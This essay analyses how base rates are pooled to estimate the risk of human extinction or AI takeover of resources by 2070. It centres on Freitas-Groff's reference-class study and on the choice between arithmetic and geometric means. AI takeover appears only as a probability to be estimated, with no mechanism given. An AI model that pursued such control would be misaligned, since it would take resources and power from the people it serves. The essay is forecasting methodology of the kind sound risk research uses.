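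These extinctions took far longer than fifty years. He gives half the weight to the assumption that AI would be no faster, in which case it would cause almost no extinctions in that time. He gives the other half to the assumption that the pace depends on computation. AI could then do within fifty years everything that humans have done to other species.

For known threats, he accepts only estimates with some basis in data or physics. The highest, extrapolated from deaths in smaller attacks, is a chance of about 1 in 90,000 a year that bioterrorism kills eight billion people. The lowest is 1 in 10<sup>660</sup> a year, for the collapse of the vacuum of space. Estimates in the product class vary almost as widely, because they depend on what counts as a defect. Manufacturers recall 58.5% of car models within fifty years, but the estimated chance of dying from recalled meat is about 1 in 5 billion.

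Freitas-Groff considers the incidents involving current AI systems uninformative about extinction. He fitted several curves to the numbers of deaths, and none passed a statistical test of fit.

He starts by weighting the estimates within a class equally, then gives less weight to those that largely repeat one another and sometimes more to one he finds especially convincing. Across classes, he gives the most weight to new species, then to known threats, and far less to the rest. He published the spreadsheet so others could try their own weights.

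He also *winsorises* the estimates before taking geometric means, replacing every 0 or 1 with the next most extreme value, because a single zero would otherwise make the mean zero. A single tiny estimate can distort the mean nearly as much. Nine estimates of one in a million and one of 10<sup>−660</sup> have a geometric mean of about 10<sup>−71</sup>, but changing the smallest estimate to one in a million raises the mean to one in a million.

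Depending on how he combines the classes, the mean risk of extinction by 2070 is about 0.03% to 4%, within the range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 mentioned earlier. For AI control of the resources people now have, the mean is about 16% to 26%, within a range of 5% to 60%. He was surprised that the risk of control was so much higher. Humans and their organisations have taken over a large share of the world's resources, and some inventions have transformed the world, but no invention has ended humanity.

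The control figures are the looser of the two sets. They average together shares, such as the 50% of land that people use, and probabilities, such as the chance that an invention transforms the world. People also hand resources to governments willingly, which they might not do with AI. Freitas-Groff calls the study rough, and it contains some slips. For example, the mean of 30.5% for automated work is lower than the smallest estimate in its class, 34.3%. Most of the rates describe what happens once superhuman AGI exists, so if it arrives in 2050, only twenty of the fifty years fall before 2070.

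### A positive rate from no extinctions

None of the threatening inventions on Freitas-Groff's list caused human extinction, yet the class has a rate of 3.94%. His formula for *n* harmless inventions is

1 / (2 + 2*n*),

which is the Beta(0.5, 0.5) version of the rule of succession. One of his counts gives nine broad categories of invention over fifty years, and the formula then gives 1/20, or 5%.

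To see how much of this comes from the record, suppose someone starts by giving each threatening invention a probability *m* of causing extinction, and gives that starting view as much weight as one observed invention. After *n* harmless inventions, the estimate is

*m* / (*n* + 1).

Freitas-Groff's formula sets *m* at 50%. Nine harmless inventions divide the starting figure by ten, whatever it was:

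| Starting probability | After nine harmless inventions |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 0.1% |

Few people would give a new invention a 50% chance of killing everyone before looking at any history. Freitas-Groff agrees that the result is probably too high and suggests treating it as an upper bound, because it leaves out everything else people know, including how long humanity has survived.

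The record doesn't rule out high rates either. If every category of threatening invention had a 40% chance of causing extinction, there would still be about a 1% chance (0.6<sup>9</sup>) of nine harmless ones in a row. Nine cases are too few to distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 5%, so the choice between them depends on the assumed prior.

### Arithmetic and geometric means

The study's two mean risks of extinction, 0.03% and 4%, are the geometric and arithmetic means of the same estimates, so the choice of mean changes the result by a factor of more than 100.

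A smaller calculation shows why. The rates for new species, known threats and past inventions are 6.69%, 0.00539% and 3.94%. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean is

(6.69% + 0.00539% + 3.94%) / 3 ≈ 3.5%.

The geometric mean is the cube root of the product:

(0.0669 × 0.0000539 × 0.0394)<sup>1/3</sup> ≈ 0.0052, or 0.52%.

Forecasters usually take the geometric mean of the odds instead of the probabilities, so that the chances of extinction and survival still add up to one. Here that gives 0.54%, almost the same as the geometric mean of the probabilities. The next table leaves out each class in turn and applies the likelihood ratio of 20 used throughout.

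| Classes included | Arithmetic mean | After a ratio of 20 | Geometric mean | After a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3.5% | 42% | 0.52% | 9% |
| Without new species | 2.0% | 29% | 0.15% | 3% |
| Without known threats | 5.3% | 53% | 5.1% | 52% |
| Without past inventions | 3.3% | 41% | 0.19% | 4% |

The highest rates dominate the arithmetic mean, while one very low rate can greatly lower the geometric mean. Dropping the known threats raises the arithmetic mean by half but the geometric mean about tenfold.

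Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, explain when each pooling rule is correct. Averaging probabilities is right when exactly one of several cases applies and nobody knows which, so each weight is the chance that its case is the right one. Equal weights then mean a one in three chance that AI is like a new species, and this case alone contributes 2.2% to the total. Being certain that asteroids are harmless would not reduce that contribution.

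The geometric mean treats every estimate as a judgment about the same case. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes it as averaging the experts' evidence. The geometric mean is exactly right if, for example, all the forecasters report the same evidence.

When forecasters start from the same prior and have independent evidence, neither mean is correct. Suppose two experts both start at 50%, and separate experiments lead each of them to 25%. Each has found evidence of 3 to 1 against the claim, so together they have 9 to 1 against it, and the right answer is 10%. If they had started at 10% and both moved up to 25%, the right answer would be 50%. Base rates from different reference classes shouldn't be combined this way, because each is a starting point, not an update from a shared one. Treating the 6.69% and 3.94% as independent updates from 50% would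 give about 0.3%, far below both.

### Why analysts disagree about the means

The main argument for the geometric mean is that it typically does better than the arithmetic mean on real data, according to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), perhaps because experts' very low probabilities affect it more. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, the geometric mean of the odds had an average Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.122 for the arithmetic mean (lower is better). Both means gave recent forecasts more weight. With equal weights the scores were 0.130 and 0.138, so the weighting mattered more than the choice of mean.

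*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues instead for the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election. Each of three experts gives a different candidate 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of the odds gives every candidate 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5%, not 100%. The arithmetic mean gives each of them a third. Defenders of the geometric mean can rescale the figures, but then a candidate's chance depends on whether anyone asked about the other two.

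The arithmetic and geometric means also fail in different ways when one source is badly wrong. If one surveyor thinks a house has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another puts it at one in ten trillion, the geometric mean is about one in 4.5 million, which is too low to rely on when deciding whether to sleep there. But if nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten, the arithmetic mean is about 1%, which is far too high.

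In a forecasting tournament, a forecaster who gives a probability of 0.005% may well know something important about the question. The 0.00539% for known extinction threats in Freitas-Groff's study reflects good knowledge of asteroids and exploding stars, but hardly any knowledge of AI. Taking the geometric mean nevertheless treats this figure as strong evidence that AI is safe. The Metaculus results are therefore a poor reason to prefer the geometric mean here, though they may be a good reason to prefer it when combining forecasts from people who have all studied AI.

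The arithmetic mean also has a weakness, because it assumes that AI is like exactly one class. AI could spread as slowly as electricity and still compete with people as a new species would. A reader of *Model Combination and Adjustment* pointed to a similar problem in machine learning. The standard Bayesian method of averaging models assumes that only one of them is correct, and it often did worse in tests than cruder methods. It did better than they did once researchers applied it to combinations of models. That remedy requires known outcomes to test the combinations against, and there are none for human extinction caused by AI.

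Some tournament organisers go further and push the pooled forecast towards 0 or 1, a step called *extremizing*. It can help when each forecaster has only part of the available information and is therefore too cautious. Multiplying the average log odds by 1.5, a factor that worked on some Metaculus questions, would turn the 0.54% into 0.04%. Extremizing makes little sense for reference classes, because they are one person's attempts to describe the same case, not forecasts from people with different information.

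### Weights, overlaps and extra classes

Choosing the weights can restart the argument that combining the classes was supposed to settle. A worried person might give new species 80% of the weight and the other two classes 10% each, while a skeptic might give the 80% to known threats.

| Method | Worried person | Skeptic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the favourite class | 6.69% | 0.00539% | about 1,200 |
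| Arithmetic mean | 5.7% | 1.1% | about 5 |
| Geometric mean | 3.1% | 0.021% | about 150 |

Combining the classes leaves the two people far apart, but much closer than if each had insisted on one class. Under the arithmetic mean, most of the narrowing comes from the change in the skeptic's estimate, because even a 10% weight on the species class adds about 0.7 percentage points to an estimate that started near zero.

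Overlap is harder to spot than an unusual weight. Of the 17 extinction estimates in Freitas-Groff's species class, 14 concern the effects of a single species, humans. Dividing the same megafauna figures by the number of apes or primates adds rows to the spreadsheet without adding observations. Freitas-Groff rightly gives largely redundant estimates less weight, but deciding how redundant they are still takes judgment. Classes can also overlap with each other. The known threats include nuclear war and synthetic biology, which would also fit naturally on a list of threatening inventions.

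People can also use overlap deliberately to shift the average. A skeptic could split the known threats into four classes, perhaps asteroids, supernovas, gamma-ray bursts and pandemics. If each had a rate of 0.00539%, the arithmetic mean of the resulting six classes would fall from 3.5% to 1.8%, and the geometric mean from 0.52% to 0.05%. A worried person could instead split another class into sloths, mammoths, giant kangaroos and flightless birds, and get means of 5.1% and 1.9%. Neither split adds any information about AI. One safeguard is to agree on the classes and their weights before calculating any rates, just as one should choose the cases in a class before checking their outcomes.

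Specific evidence may already have affected the weights. Suppose someone starts with equal weights, then raises the species class to 80% because AI systems can make plans, which moves the arithmetic mean from 3.5% to 5.7%. If they think the ability to plan is also part of the evidence for a likelihood ratio of 20, they have already used a factor of about 1.7 and should apply only the remaining 12, which gives 42%. Applying the full 20 counts the ability to plan twice and gives 55%. With the geometric mean, the same double counting gives 39% instead of 9%.

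Freitas-Groff accepts that combining classes won't end reference class tennis, since there are many classes to choose from. But he argues that some are more plausible than others, and that the spread of rates gives a sense of what is reasonable. The spread also shows which class someone must rely on to reach a particular estimate. Only the share of megafauna that humans wiped out gives a chance of extinction well above the low double digits. Someone who starts at 50% is therefore assuming that AI would affect people much as people affected mammoths, and can reasonably be asked to defend that assumption.

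That is a good use of the study, and it applies to low estimates as well as high ones. Someone who starts at one in a million has to explain why inventions, species and even most of the product recalls should count for almost nothing. Freitas-Groff concludes that worrying about AI is not a case of "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny probability of an enormous loss dictates what to do. However, the true probability could still lie outside the range of estimates. All six classes could be misleading in the same direction, since none contains an invention more intelligent than its makers.

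Cases within a class can also suggest which details to examine. Humans wiped out 62% to 80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. Freitas-Groff sees a parallel with the worry that AI capabilities might jump too quickly for people to adapt. The parallel assumes that the animals that lived alongside humans for longer survived because they had time to adjust, but it doesn't depend on how much weight the species class deserves.

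### A separate class for each step

Averaging base rates makes sense only when they estimate the same probability. For example, the mean of the share of AI deadlines missed and the share of megafauna wiped out would be meaningless. The alternative is to divide an AI risk claim into arrival, transformation and catastrophe, find a suitable reference class for each, and multiply the base rates.

For arrival by 2100, Davidson's priors give 20%. Freitas-Groff's major inventions suggest 13.67% for transformation, and his species class suggests 6.69% for extinction. Ignoring the differences in time period, the product is

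0.20 × 0.1367 × 0.0669 ≈ 0.18%.

Someone who relies on measured trends might put the probability of arrival at 90%, which raises the total to 0.82%. They might also think that a machine able to do almost any mental work is far more likely to transform the world than a typical major invention. Raising the probability of transformation to 80% brings the total to 4.8%. The calculation shows where the two people disagree, and neither change depends on the mammoths.

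The second change also shows the main difficulty, which is that each rate should be conditional on the steps before it, and few historical classes provide such a rate. The list of major inventions includes many that could do only one job, so its rate of transformation is too low for AI that can do nearly every job. The species rate is too high if people would have a chance to shape AI's goals.

Anyone can also make a product of probabilities small by adding steps. Six steps with a 60% chance each give a combined chance of about 4.7%. This is fair if disaster requires all six. But if there are three independent routes to disaster, each with a 4.7% chance, the chance that at least one leads there is about 13%.

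A subtler error comes from averaging the classes at each step before multiplying. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is like electricity or like a new species:

| If AI is like | Arrival | Transformation | Catastrophe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 30% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| A new species | 80% | 80% | 40% | 25.6% |
| Average of the two | 55% | 45% | about 20% | 5.0% if multiplied across |

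The correct total is 12.8%, the average of the two products. Multiplying the averages across the bottom row gives only 5.0%, because it treats the steps as independent. They aren't independent in this example, since the kind of AI that is most likely to arrive and transform the world is also the most dangerous. A forecaster who is unsure which comparison fits should therefore calculate the total under each one, then average the totals.
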